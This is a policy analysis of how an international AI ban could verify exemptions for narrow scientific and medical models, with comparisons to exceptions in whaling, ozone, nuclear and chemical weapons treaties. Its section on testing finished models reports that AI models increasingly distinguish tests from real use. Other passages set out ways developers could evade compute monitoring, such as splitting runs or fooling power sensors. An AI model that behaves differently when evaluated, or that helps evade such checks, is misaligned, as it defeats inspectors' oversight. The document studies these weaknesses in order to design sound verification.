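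Checking most of a model's training data is much easier than checking all of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, describes methods that could verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data but not necessarily a rule about 100% of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computation. The unverified data matters when an exemption depends on a model never having learned from human language. The remaining tenth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would be 10²³ FLOP, ten times the amount at which the treaty starts to require approval.

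### What 16 chips can do

These checks fail if the university can train a different model somewhere else. The treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips outside declared, monitored facilities is meant to prevent this. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with low-precision (8-bit) numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer gets half of that, so 16 chips would do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The table shows how long some jobs would take at that speed.

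| Job | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 1,000 long examples | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 42 minutes |
| Reaching the level that requires approval | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Training the university's protein predictor, or reaching the post-training ceiling | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Reaching the ban on training runs | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

The chip limit makes the largest runs impractical but does little to prevent smaller ones. The university would break the treaty if it trained its predictor in secret, but it could finish in ten weeks without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

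A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, said in a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that an H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home. By that measure, sixteen of them would be no more conspicuous than a small block of flats.

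A developer could also split a large training run across smaller data centres that look innocent, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns. Ten clusters of 16 chips could in theory reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, but in practice they would take longer because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. The treaty counts separate groups of chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same job, and it forbids owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. These rules are sensible, but inspectors would have to find the small clusters before applying them.

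### Re-running part of the work

Suppose the university trains its model in a declared facility. The inspector has seen a set of protein data and some code, but still needs to check that they produced the finished model. The most promising way is to repeat part of the training.

The university would save a checkpoint at regular intervals and record which data it used between checkpoints. The inspector would pick a few intervals at random, load the checkpoint from the start of each, and repeat the training on trusted chips with the declared data and code. If the university had secretly added English text, the result would not match the next saved checkpoint. In his talk, Scher compared this to cryptocurrency, where checking an answer is much faster than finding it.

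If the run has 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them takes about 6% as much compute as the original training. If the university falsified 50 intervals, the inspector has a better than 95% chance of catching at least one. If it falsified a single interval, the chance is 6%. That low chance is tolerable for pre-training, because a thousandth of the run would not teach a protein model to write fluent English.

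Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Researchers still need tests that can detect data and code written to fool the re-run. Identical calculations can also give slightly different results on different machines, so the inspector has to decide how large a mismatch is suspicious. The inspector also has to account for the chips at all hours, because the university could honestly declare its protein run and train a chatbot on the same machines overnight. Baker and colleagues would use power meters or other sensors to estimate the chips' total work and compare it with the total the operator declared.

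An early laboratory test of such sensors is encouraging. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current while the chip ran a small language model or sat idle. He then fitted a program to recognise those patterns and flag everything else. The program caught nearly all the hidden training, including training that alternated with ordinary use, although it was fitted without any examples of training.

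Kimpson found that the method can fail if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the normal patterns. The program can then miss hidden training later without raising any false alarms that might warn the inspector. He also tested only one chip, and a real data centre would have thousands. Even a perfect sensor would show only that a chip was training something, not whether it was a protein model or a chatbot, so someone would still have to look at the data.

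Traffic between machines could provide a more detailed record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the chips. They would still have to check that the declared work produced that traffic and that the work was legal.

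### Testing the finished model

A clean training history is strong but not conclusive evidence of narrowness, because models sometimes develop abilities that nobody planned. The inspector could therefore test the finished model outside its field.

Suppose the inspector gives the protein predictor 300 tasks unrelated to biology, and it fails them all. If its true success rate on such tasks were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the model would have to fail all of about 3,000 tasks. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 300 were ten slight variations on each of 30 problems, they might provide little more evidence than 30 tasks, and the limit would be nearly 10%.

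A success rate of 1% might still be useful to someone who can keep trying, because 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If a computer can recognise the right answer, as it can with a formal mathematical proof or a faster piece of code, the user has effectively solved the problem. The same rate would be much less useful for legal advice, since a lawyer would have to read through the 300 answers to find a good one.

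The bigger problem is that the result applies only to that kind of task, presented in that way. Breslow and colleagues would have missed Evo 2's rule-learning if they had typed their puzzles in English instead of DNA letters. The software around a model also affects the result, as GPT-6 Astra's two puzzle scores showed. A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the inspector tested it badly. An inspector should therefore test each model in the format it was trained on, with good software around it, and preferably after some fine-tuning. The result could still go out of date because, as Scher and colleagues point out, somebody might discover a way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better.

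A general model may also behave differently because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model can do that, its failure at 300 tasks during an inspection is poor evidence that it would fail at them for a customer. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest company might also recognise an inspector's questions from their wording or the network address they came from, and fake the answers, although this may be hard to do. The treaty would reduce this risk by having its own officials run the tests in monitored facilities, but that would not stop the model from recognising the tests.

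A model trained only on proteins is very unlikely to recognise a test, because nothing in its data describes tests or inspectors. Test results are therefore most reliable for scientific models built from scratch and least reliable for general chatbots that a company has relabelled as specialist products, even though these chatbots need checking much more.

### After release

Once the university releases its predictor, someone could fine-tune it, connect it to other software or copy it.

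Fine-tuning is the hardest change to detect by monitoring computing power, since it can take less than an hour on an unmonitored cluster. This is probably not a serious problem for protein models. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless, so an unreported fine-tuning run below that level is unlikely to turn a protein model into a capable general one. Better algorithms will gradually weaken that argument, and it hardly applies to specialist products such as TxGemma, which already have general abilities.

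If one company hosts the model, an inspector can check whether it has changed. The inspector would compare a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the fingerprint of the file in use. The company could show the inspector the approved file while running a different one, so the inspector would also need to re-run a sample of past requests through the approved model and check that the answers match. Baker and colleagues discuss extending this kind of re-running from training to everyday use. The company would have to store its customers' requests, which for a medical product might include patients' details.

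Connecting the model to new tools doesn't change its weights, so a fingerprint of the weights would stay the same. The inspector would have to examine the surrounding software, including which programs the model can call and how many steps it can take before a person has to approve the next one. In a monitored facility, network records could also show which outside systems the model contacts. Even then, Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

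If the university publishes the weights, inspectors can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers. The last useful check would come before publication, and it should cover what other people could do to the model. An inspector might use a fixed amount of computation, such as 10²¹ FLOP (about 18 hours on 16 chips), to try to teach it skills outside its field. If the inspector succeeded, the model should not be released under an exemption for narrow AI. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar method to test how much further training would undo their data filtering.

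### Which properties are easiest to inspect?

Because ability is so hard to measure, a law could rely on properties that usually go with narrowness and are easier to check.

| Property | How an inspector would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type of training data | Scan the files and re-run part of the training | Misses small amounts of hidden data and later fine-tuning |
| Form of input and output | Read the code and run the model | People can disguise other tasks as DNA or protein letters |
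| Autonomy | Count the steps it can take without approval | A software update can change it in minutes |
| Network access | Examine the facility's connections | Reveals nothing about ability, and nobody can check a downloaded copy |

For scientific models built from scratch, the best tests are the type of data and the form of the output. If a model can only output amino-acid letters, an inspector can confirm this in an afternoon, and a developer who wanted it to write English would have to add new parts and train it on a large amount of text. Evo 2's rule-learning shows that a model with restricted output can still have some general ability, but that ability was weak, and a person would have to translate each problem into DNA letters first.

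Training data and outputs don't help an inspector check a general model, which has learned from almost every kind of text and can write about anything. That leaves only autonomy and network access, which can change overnight. A drafter could reasonably exempt scientific models after a single inspection of their data and outputs, and require continuing checks on any system that contains a language model.

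### What inspectors can do now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement on AI. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies depend on people. The other three are security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews almost immediately, though nobody knows how well these would work against a small group of loyal employees. The researchers expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially.

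Engineers could fit sensors and some traffic-recording devices to chips already in use, but the strongest traffic-recording devices need redesigned hardware around the chips. Security features built into the chips would reveal the most, and some versions are already common. However, owners may be able to tamper with them, and governments might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, think it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a government secretly trying to break them. Until then, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that control through hardware is technically feasible but "unevenly mature in practice".

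Inspectors could also slow down the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires the groups to exchange updates constantly, while answering users' questions requires very little communication between them. Slow connections would let a company run existing models but make large training runs inefficient. They would hinder the training of a large protein model just as much, so a facility that trained permitted scientific models would need fast connections and closer supervision. This method may also stop working if developers change how they build AI. Scher and Thiergart think that re-running work and giving inspectors access to code would very likely remain useful after such a change, whereas limits on connections are closely tied to current training methods.

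Most of this research is about very large systems. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and say their methods don't necessarily work for small models, which are typically narrow. Training the university's predictor would take 1,000 H100s little more than a day. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and enforce agreements, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. Baker and colleagues see some advantage in this limited scope, because it gives governments less reason to intrude on small-scale work. Few people would want a treaty inspector in every biology department, but an exempted laboratory could also be a good place to hide forbidden research.

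### Telling permitted work from forbidden research

Small laboratories can do important AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half of what the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need a bigger and more visible run to find out which of their ideas work at scale.

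The 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, some of which are not ready to use. Scher would pay special attention to organisations whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden kind, which could include a laboratory that designs new neural networks for proteins. Inspectors could work there full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance. An AI system could also read all of the laboratory's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see its trade secrets. Somebody would have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that none of it was written to trick the system.

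In his 2025 talk, Scher gave the example of a former AI company employee whose start-up claims to make a permitted product. Inspectors could interview the researchers to check the claim. He said he wasn't sure all of this would work, and called it a "kitchen sink approach". Interviews are a reasonable method if people do the research, since a start-up's staff would have to agree on a false story and keep to it to deceive inspectors.

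These methods are much less useful if AI does the research. Suppose a drug company has permission to use an older general model as a chemistry assistant, but also uses it at night to develop training algorithms. The model's weights, tools and network connections could be the same as when an inspector approved them. Only the content of its work would be different, so inspectors would have to read the company's requests or have software read them. Some AI companies already scan requests for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues don't know how complete that monitoring is, or whether it would remain reliable with more capable models.

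## How have exceptions in earlier bans behaved?

A company that used a medical exemption as cover for forbidden AI research would be following an old pattern. Governments have written exceptions into bans on whaling, ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear explosions and chemical weapons. One exception for ozone-destroying chemicals shrank to nothing over twenty years, while the exception for scientific whaling grew until a court ruled against its use.

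### Whales killed for science

Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets any member government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number and the conditions itself. It must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, but doesn't need the Commission's consent. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so a research expedition could lawfully sell its catch as meat.

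While commercial whaling was legal, few people had a reason to use the exception. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, Japan killed 840 whales under permit in the 31 years before the Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling, or about 27 a year. The moratorium began with the 1985/86 Antarctic season. Japan had lodged an objection, which freed it from the ban, but withdrew the objection under American pressure and immediately announced a research hunt in the Antarctic.

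According to the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches*, Japan took 1,941 minke whales in 1986/87, its last commercial season in the Antarctic, and 273 in 1987/88, its first season under permit. It added a North Pacific programme in 1994, and by 2005 the two programmes together were killing more than 1,200 whales a year. Permit catches up to the end of the 2009 North Pacific season totalled 12,726, or nearly 580 a year, more than twenty times the rate of such catches before the moratorium. Even so, the ban had an effect, because the 2005 total was less than half of Japan's commercial catch in 1986.

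The growth came partly from the research plans. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which designed and ran Japan's programmes, lists an annual target of 330 Antarctic minke whales at first, 440 from 1995, and 935 from 2005, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback whales from 2005. Scientists can nearly always give a reason for a larger sample, and Article VIII gave nobody outside Japan the power to refuse. Iceland used the same article to kill about 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024).

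Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over its second Antarctic whaling programme. In March 2014 the court ruled, by twelve votes to four, that the programme fell outside the exception because, as Fitzmaurice and Rydberg summarise the ruling, the whaling was not for the purposes of scientific research. The judges held that a government's own view of its purpose is not decisive, and asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it, which used data from nine whales.

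The ruling ended one programme but left Article VIII in place. The International Whaling Commission asked governments in *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) to issue no more permits until it and its scientists had reviewed the research. Japan started a new Antarctic programme in the 2015/16 season, with a target of 333 minke whales, before the full Commission had met again. In 2016 the Commission declared that countries would need its approval, but it cannot enforce this, as The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* pointed out.

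Japan's permits ended in 2019, when the country left the convention, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*. Japan now hunts whales commercially in its own waters, and its Fisheries Agency still sends catch figures to the Commission's scientists. The exception fell out of use because the country that relied on it most no longer needed it, not because the court or the Commission closed it.

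### One fumigant, two exceptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil and cargo, but it also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing it from 2005, and developing countries from 2015. The treaty has separate exceptions for "critical" uses and for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which keeps pests from travelling with traded goods.

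To get a critical-use exemption, a government must nominate a specific use and show that it meets a test. The test, quoted in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, requires that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A committee of independent experts reviews the nomination and recommends an amount. The treaty's members then decide together, usually for one specified year at a time. The government must report how much its users consumed and how much remains in stock.

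The table gives the tonnes that the members approved for each year. The figures up to 2024 come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), and the last is from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. The total rises in 2015 because developing countries joined the scheme that year.

| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
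|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 2.85 |

The scheme didn't look promising at the start. Down To Earth (2004) reported that in March 2004 members agreed to more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005, and that they added another 2,600 later in 2004. The United States received 9,553 tonnes, about 60% of the eventual total.

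Refusals explain only a small part of the decline. Governments asked for 18,704 tonnes for 2005 and received 86% of it, while for 2014 they asked for 484 tonnes and received all of it. They asked for less because growers were switching to other pest controls, which the rules encouraged. Each government had to have a plan for phasing out its critical uses, avoid increasing its consumption, and argue its case again each time it asked. In the United States, ginger, tobacco, golf courses and pistachios were among the uses that dropped off as growers adopted alternatives, according to EPA's *List of Critical Uses*.

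The figures overstate how fast growers switched, because growers were also using up old supplies. EPA's *Methyl Bromide* shows the American pre-ban stockpile falling from 16,422 tonnes at the end of 2003 to 158 tonnes at the end of 2014.

An exemption can persist when a banned product has no accepted substitute, as happened with Canada's strawberry growers. Nurseries on Prince Edward Island used methyl bromide to treat soil, and the provincial government rejected the main chemical alternatives because it feared for the groundwater. Canada's exemption stayed at 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020, although annual reviews required Canada to keep justifying it. Canada eventually promised not to ask for an exemption in 2026, and no other country asked for one either.

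The quarantine exception has no cap or expiry date, and countries don't need outside approval for the amount they use. In 2024 the world produced 8,935 tonnes of methyl bromide for it, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026). That is more than 2,000 times that year's critical-use total. The Panel thinks several alternatives work at least as well for pre-shipment treatment, and that tighter limits could prevent about as many emissions as the critical-use process eliminated.

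Part of the reason is that exporters can't always choose a substitute. India, for example, requires Uruguay to fumigate its logs with methyl bromide before shipping them. Relabelling has also played a part. The United States is the only country that counts treating nursery soil as a quarantine use. Other countries put the same practice under the critical-use rules and phased it out. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes of methyl bromide under the quarantine label in 2009, three times as much as the whole world received for critical uses in 2014.

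New Zealand cut its quarantine use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. Its stricter limits on emissions made the fumigant more expensive, and exporters turned to other treatments or stripped the bark from their logs. Some of the fumigation moved to India, so global use fell by less than New Zealand's did. Still, it seems clear that a government can reduce use under this exception if it wants to.

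### Explosions for peaceful purposes

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals, release natural gas and create underground storage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive device, even for peaceful purposes. Article V instead offered them peaceful explosions, which countries with the devices would provide at low cost under international observation.

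Nobody carried out an explosion under Article V, but the idea of a peaceful explosion mattered elsewhere. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 explosions for civilian purposes, about a sixth of the 715 Soviet tests counted in a United Nations paper. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues use as a model for a numerical limit, didn't apply to peaceful explosions, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate a second treaty in 1976 to cover them.

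India exploited the ambiguity most openly. In May 1974 it set off an underground nuclear explosion and said it was for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty didn't forbid the test and Article V didn't permit it. But Canada had earlier supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States its heavy water, on the condition that India use them peacefully. India argued that a peaceful explosion met that condition. In 1998 it tested five more devices and declared itself a nuclear power.

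A nuclear device for digging a canal works the same way as a bomb, so inspecting it can't show whether its owner's purpose is peaceful. Negotiators therefore abandoned the distinction between peaceful and military explosions. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* says the 1996 treaty covers weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosions". China pushed for a civilian exception until late in the talks, then accepted a clause that lets a later conference consider one, but only by consensus.

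Removing the exception also made violations easier to prove, because monitoring stations only have to detect an explosion, and nobody has to establish its purpose. The treaty is still not in force, but its network of more than 300 stations has detected all six North Korean tests, according to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that governments now read Article V in light of the test ban, so in practice the category of peaceful nuclear explosions no longer exists.

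### Chemicals with lawful uses

That solution wasn't available to the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, because industry needs many of the chemicals that can kill people. Hydrogen cyanide, a weapon in the First World War, is also one of the substitutes for methyl bromide in treating imported fruit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for "purposes not prohibited" and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The condition on quantity gives inspectors something to check. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A few tonnes would be normal for an ink maker, but hundreds of tonnes with hardly any ink sales would need an explanation.

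Three lists, called schedules, determine how closely governments and inspectors watch each chemical. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no commercial use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, have modest commercial uses, and a plant must declare them above a threshold that ranges from one kilogram to one tonne. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including hydrogen cyanide, and plants must declare them above 30 tonnes. In a normal year, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects roughly 240 of the nearly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection.

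No inspection is publicly known to have found a weapons programme inside a declared commercial chemical plant. Companies may have kept to the rules, or inspections may be too sparse to catch violations, but most chemical companies have little to gain from making weapons. The known abuses happened away from the inspected plants. International investigators found that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on civilians. Chlorine isn't on any schedule because its ordinary uses are so common, but the schedules only help inspectors decide where to look. The ban itself depends on purpose, so the attacks were still illegal.

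The exception for law enforcement was vaguer and caused more trouble. Governments must declare the names of their riot-control agents but not the amounts. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic based on fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception covered such drugs. In December 2021 the convention's members voted that using them as aerosols was not a legitimate law-enforcement purpose.

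### What the growing exceptions had in common

The table compares these exceptions on four features that might predict exemption creep.

| Exception | Who grants it | Does it expire? | Are quantities reported? | Is there a substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific whaling | The whalers' own government | No | Yes | Partly, through research that doesn't kill whales | Grew more than twentyfold |
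| Methyl bromide, critical uses | The treaty's members together | Yes, usually after a year | Yes | Increasingly | Shrank to nothing |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Each country for itself | No | Yes, with errors | For many uses | Still about 8,000 tonnes a year |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Each nuclear power for itself | No | Partly | Usually | Abandoned in 1996 |
| Chemicals for industry | The convention, by purpose | No | Above set amounts | Often not | Little known abuse |

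Who grants the exception seems to matter most. The users' own government decided in the two cases where an exception grew or stayed large, while other countries shared the decision in the one case where it disappeared. Reporting did much less by itself. Japan reported every whale it caught, which gave its critics accurate figures but no way to reduce the catch. Under the critical-use scheme, the same kind of figures affected the exception's size because members used them to set the next year's amount.

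An exception also needs a rule that makes applicants consider substitutes. Biologists could learn a good deal about whales from skin samples and sightings, and the International Court of Justice criticised Japan for giving too little thought to such methods. Article VIII of the whaling convention didn't require Japan to consider them, whereas the Montreal Protocol's critical-use test did require applicants to consider substitutes. Expiry dates are useful mainly because they make applicants do so again.

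The chemical weapons case shows that an exception can last without an expiry date or individual approval if its users have no strong wish to do what the ban forbids. Motives differed in the other cases too. The whalers wanted to go on whaling, while most strawberry growers only wanted healthy plants. Five famous examples therefore can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the users' motives. AI companies are probably more like the whalers, because many of the firms that would ask for exemptions also want to build more capable general models.

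### Where AI differs

Growers used up their methyl bromide and had to come back for more, although the American stockpile took about a decade to disappear. A trained model doesn't run out, so after a developer's exemption expired, anyone who had copied the weights could go on using them for as long as they kept the files. An exemption that expires would therefore work much better for a model that one company hosts, which an authority could order offline in a day, than for one with published weights.

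People can also change a model after approval. A grower who used fumigant approved for strawberries on tomatoes would break the rules, but the gas would be no more powerful. A short fine-tuning run, by contrast, might give a general model a new ability, so an approval would have to cover later changes.

Quantities are also harder to interpret for AI. A tonne of methyl bromide did as much damage in 2020 as in 2015, so Canada's flat allowance permitted the same amount of harm each year. A flat allowance of training computation would permit more capable models each year as algorithms improved.

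An authority could still borrow the quantity test from the chemical weapons rule on types and quantities, because chips can be counted. A hospital that wanted far more computing power than it needed to read its scans would look as suspicious as the ink maker. Types are harder to judge, since the same chatbot can read a scan report and write training code. In that respect a general model is closer to the nuclear device, whose purpose nobody could tell by examining it. But the negotiators in 1996 could give up peaceful nuclear explosions because hardly anyone needed them, whereas many people now rely on general-purpose AI.

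The critical-use test would carry over best. Whether the authority exempted categories or licensed cases, it could require anyone who wanted a general model to show that no narrow system would do the job. A breast-screening service would fail that test today, because the Swedish trial got good results with specialised software. A mathematician working on open problems would probably pass. The authority would have to keep reapplying the test as narrow tools improved, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for twenty years.

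## Should permitted AI be exempted by category or licensed case by case?

A government that wants to keep medical AI legal under a ban can exempt a class of systems that anyone may build, or require each developer to apply for a licence. A categorical exemption is cheap, and developers know in advance whether their systems are allowed, but they can design their products or word their paperwork to fit the description. A licence fits the individual system better, but it is slower and more expensive, and officials who review the same few companies year after year may come to share the companies' views.

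### Rules, standards and licences

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when a law gets its content. A speed limit is a rule because legislators decide what counts as too fast before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules typically cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and enforce, since every driver and judge has to work out what they mean. A rule is therefore usually cheaper when many people do much the same thing.

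Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), treats a law's precision separately from its timing. The distinction matters for carve-outs because a category can be set in advance and still be very vague. Scher and colleagues exempt application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Although worded like a rule, this exemption is closer to a standard in practice, because researchers on the boundary can't know whether they qualify until an official decides. The treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a true rule. A licence falls in between, because an official judges one case at a time, as a court would, but before the developer acts.

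Liability applies after harm occurs, and that timing matters especially for a ban on superintelligence. A court can fine a reckless driver after a crash and expect other drivers to take notice, but after a loss of control there may be nobody left to sue. Aguirre relies on lawsuits to discourage dangerous combinations of abilities in the near term, but he says liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale harm from a new technology.

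### Clearing medical devices by similarity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both methods for medical devices. Many simple products, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Most moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The riskiest devices, such as new heart valves, need full approval based on evidence of their own safety and effectiveness.

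The difference in review time can be very large. In a 1996 case, *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the US Supreme Court cited averages of 1,200 hours of official time for a full review and 20 hours for a 510(k) review. These figures are old but useful for a rough calculation. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and nearly all of them went through 510(k). At the 1996 rates, clearing 1,200 devices by similarity would take 14 officials about a year, while full reviews would take nearly 850 officials the same time.

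The main criticism of 510(k) is that small differences between each device and the one it is compared with add up. In 2005 the FDA cleared a DePuy metal-on-metal hip implant without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its hips of this type in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. Researchers later traced the implant's chain of comparisons back more than five decades, to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned. AI devices show a similar pattern. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023 that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied had relied on a comparison with a device that didn't use AI.

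An exemption for AI models "similar to" an already exempt model would have the same weakness. If each new model could use 50% more training computation than the last, the tenth successor could use about 58 times as much as the original, although no single step would look alarming. The authority could avoid most of this drift by comparing every applicant with the original model instead of the most recent one.

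The FDA has a better approach to models that change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make to an AI device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This would suit an exempted scan reader that needs retraining whenever a hospital buys a new scanner. But the FDA reviews whether a device is safe and works for its intended use, not what else it can do, so a general chatbot could pass review as a reader of chest X-rays and keep all its other abilities.

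### Lists and presumptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places strict duties on AI for listed uses, including sorting job applicants, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. A developer can avoid those duties if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer makes that assessment itself and must document it. This saves officials a lot of work, but a similar provision in a ban would let the companies with the most to gain decide whether they were exempt.

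The Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Copying this exemption into a ban would be a serious mistake, because almost anyone building advanced AI could describe the work as research. The exemption does less damage in the Act because the Act mainly regulates products. As Aguirre points out, the Act limits the deployment of dangerous systems in the EU but does not prevent their development.

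For general-purpose models, the Act combines a compute threshold with case-by-case decisions. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission and take extra precautions. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so officials can correct errors in both directions. Under the treaty, by contrast, a developer cannot rebut the presumption that an unauthorised run aims at superintelligence.

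A rebuttable presumption is harder to use in a ban. In Europe, a developer can support its argument with tests of the finished model. A ban would require the argument before training, when the only evidence is the plan, the data and the form of the model's output. That evidence might be enough for a protein model, but it would hardly be enough for a chatbot.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that rules on AI use fall first on users, and that the cost of compliance can deter them from adopting AI. An exemption for medical uses could likewise leave a hospital with most of the paperwork. Carnegie Endowment also criticises rules based on training computation because they become outdated quickly and overlook scaffolding.

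Updating the law could be slow. Aguirre notes that the AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. With efficiency tripling every year, a threshold set in the first draft would be about 47 times too loose by the time the law took effect. A ban would therefore need officials who could change the thresholds faster than a legislature can.

### Two governments and one medical model

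Scher and colleagues exempt application-specific research as a category but require a licence for large training runs. A division of the technical body answers questions about what the research category covers and can revise its boundary. If the division published its answers, they would gradually turn the vague category into more precise rules.

A medical model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP needs an exception, which either the United States or China can veto, and then approval from both countries' inspectors, so each government has two chances to refuse. Even for smaller runs, the "presumption of approval" that the technical body can offer doesn't clearly bind the inspectors. The drafters should specify whether it does.

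If an American hospital group applied for an exception and the Director-General agreed, China could still veto it. China may believe that the model is a general chatbot with a medical label. It may also want the United States to stop blocking a Chinese carmaker's application. The draft does not require a government to explain a veto or to cast it by a deadline, so the hospital group might never learn the reason.

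The United States could start the treaty's dispute procedure. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to respond. If that failed, the case would go to the Executive Council, which at first consists of the same two governments and can only act by consensus, so the veto would stand.

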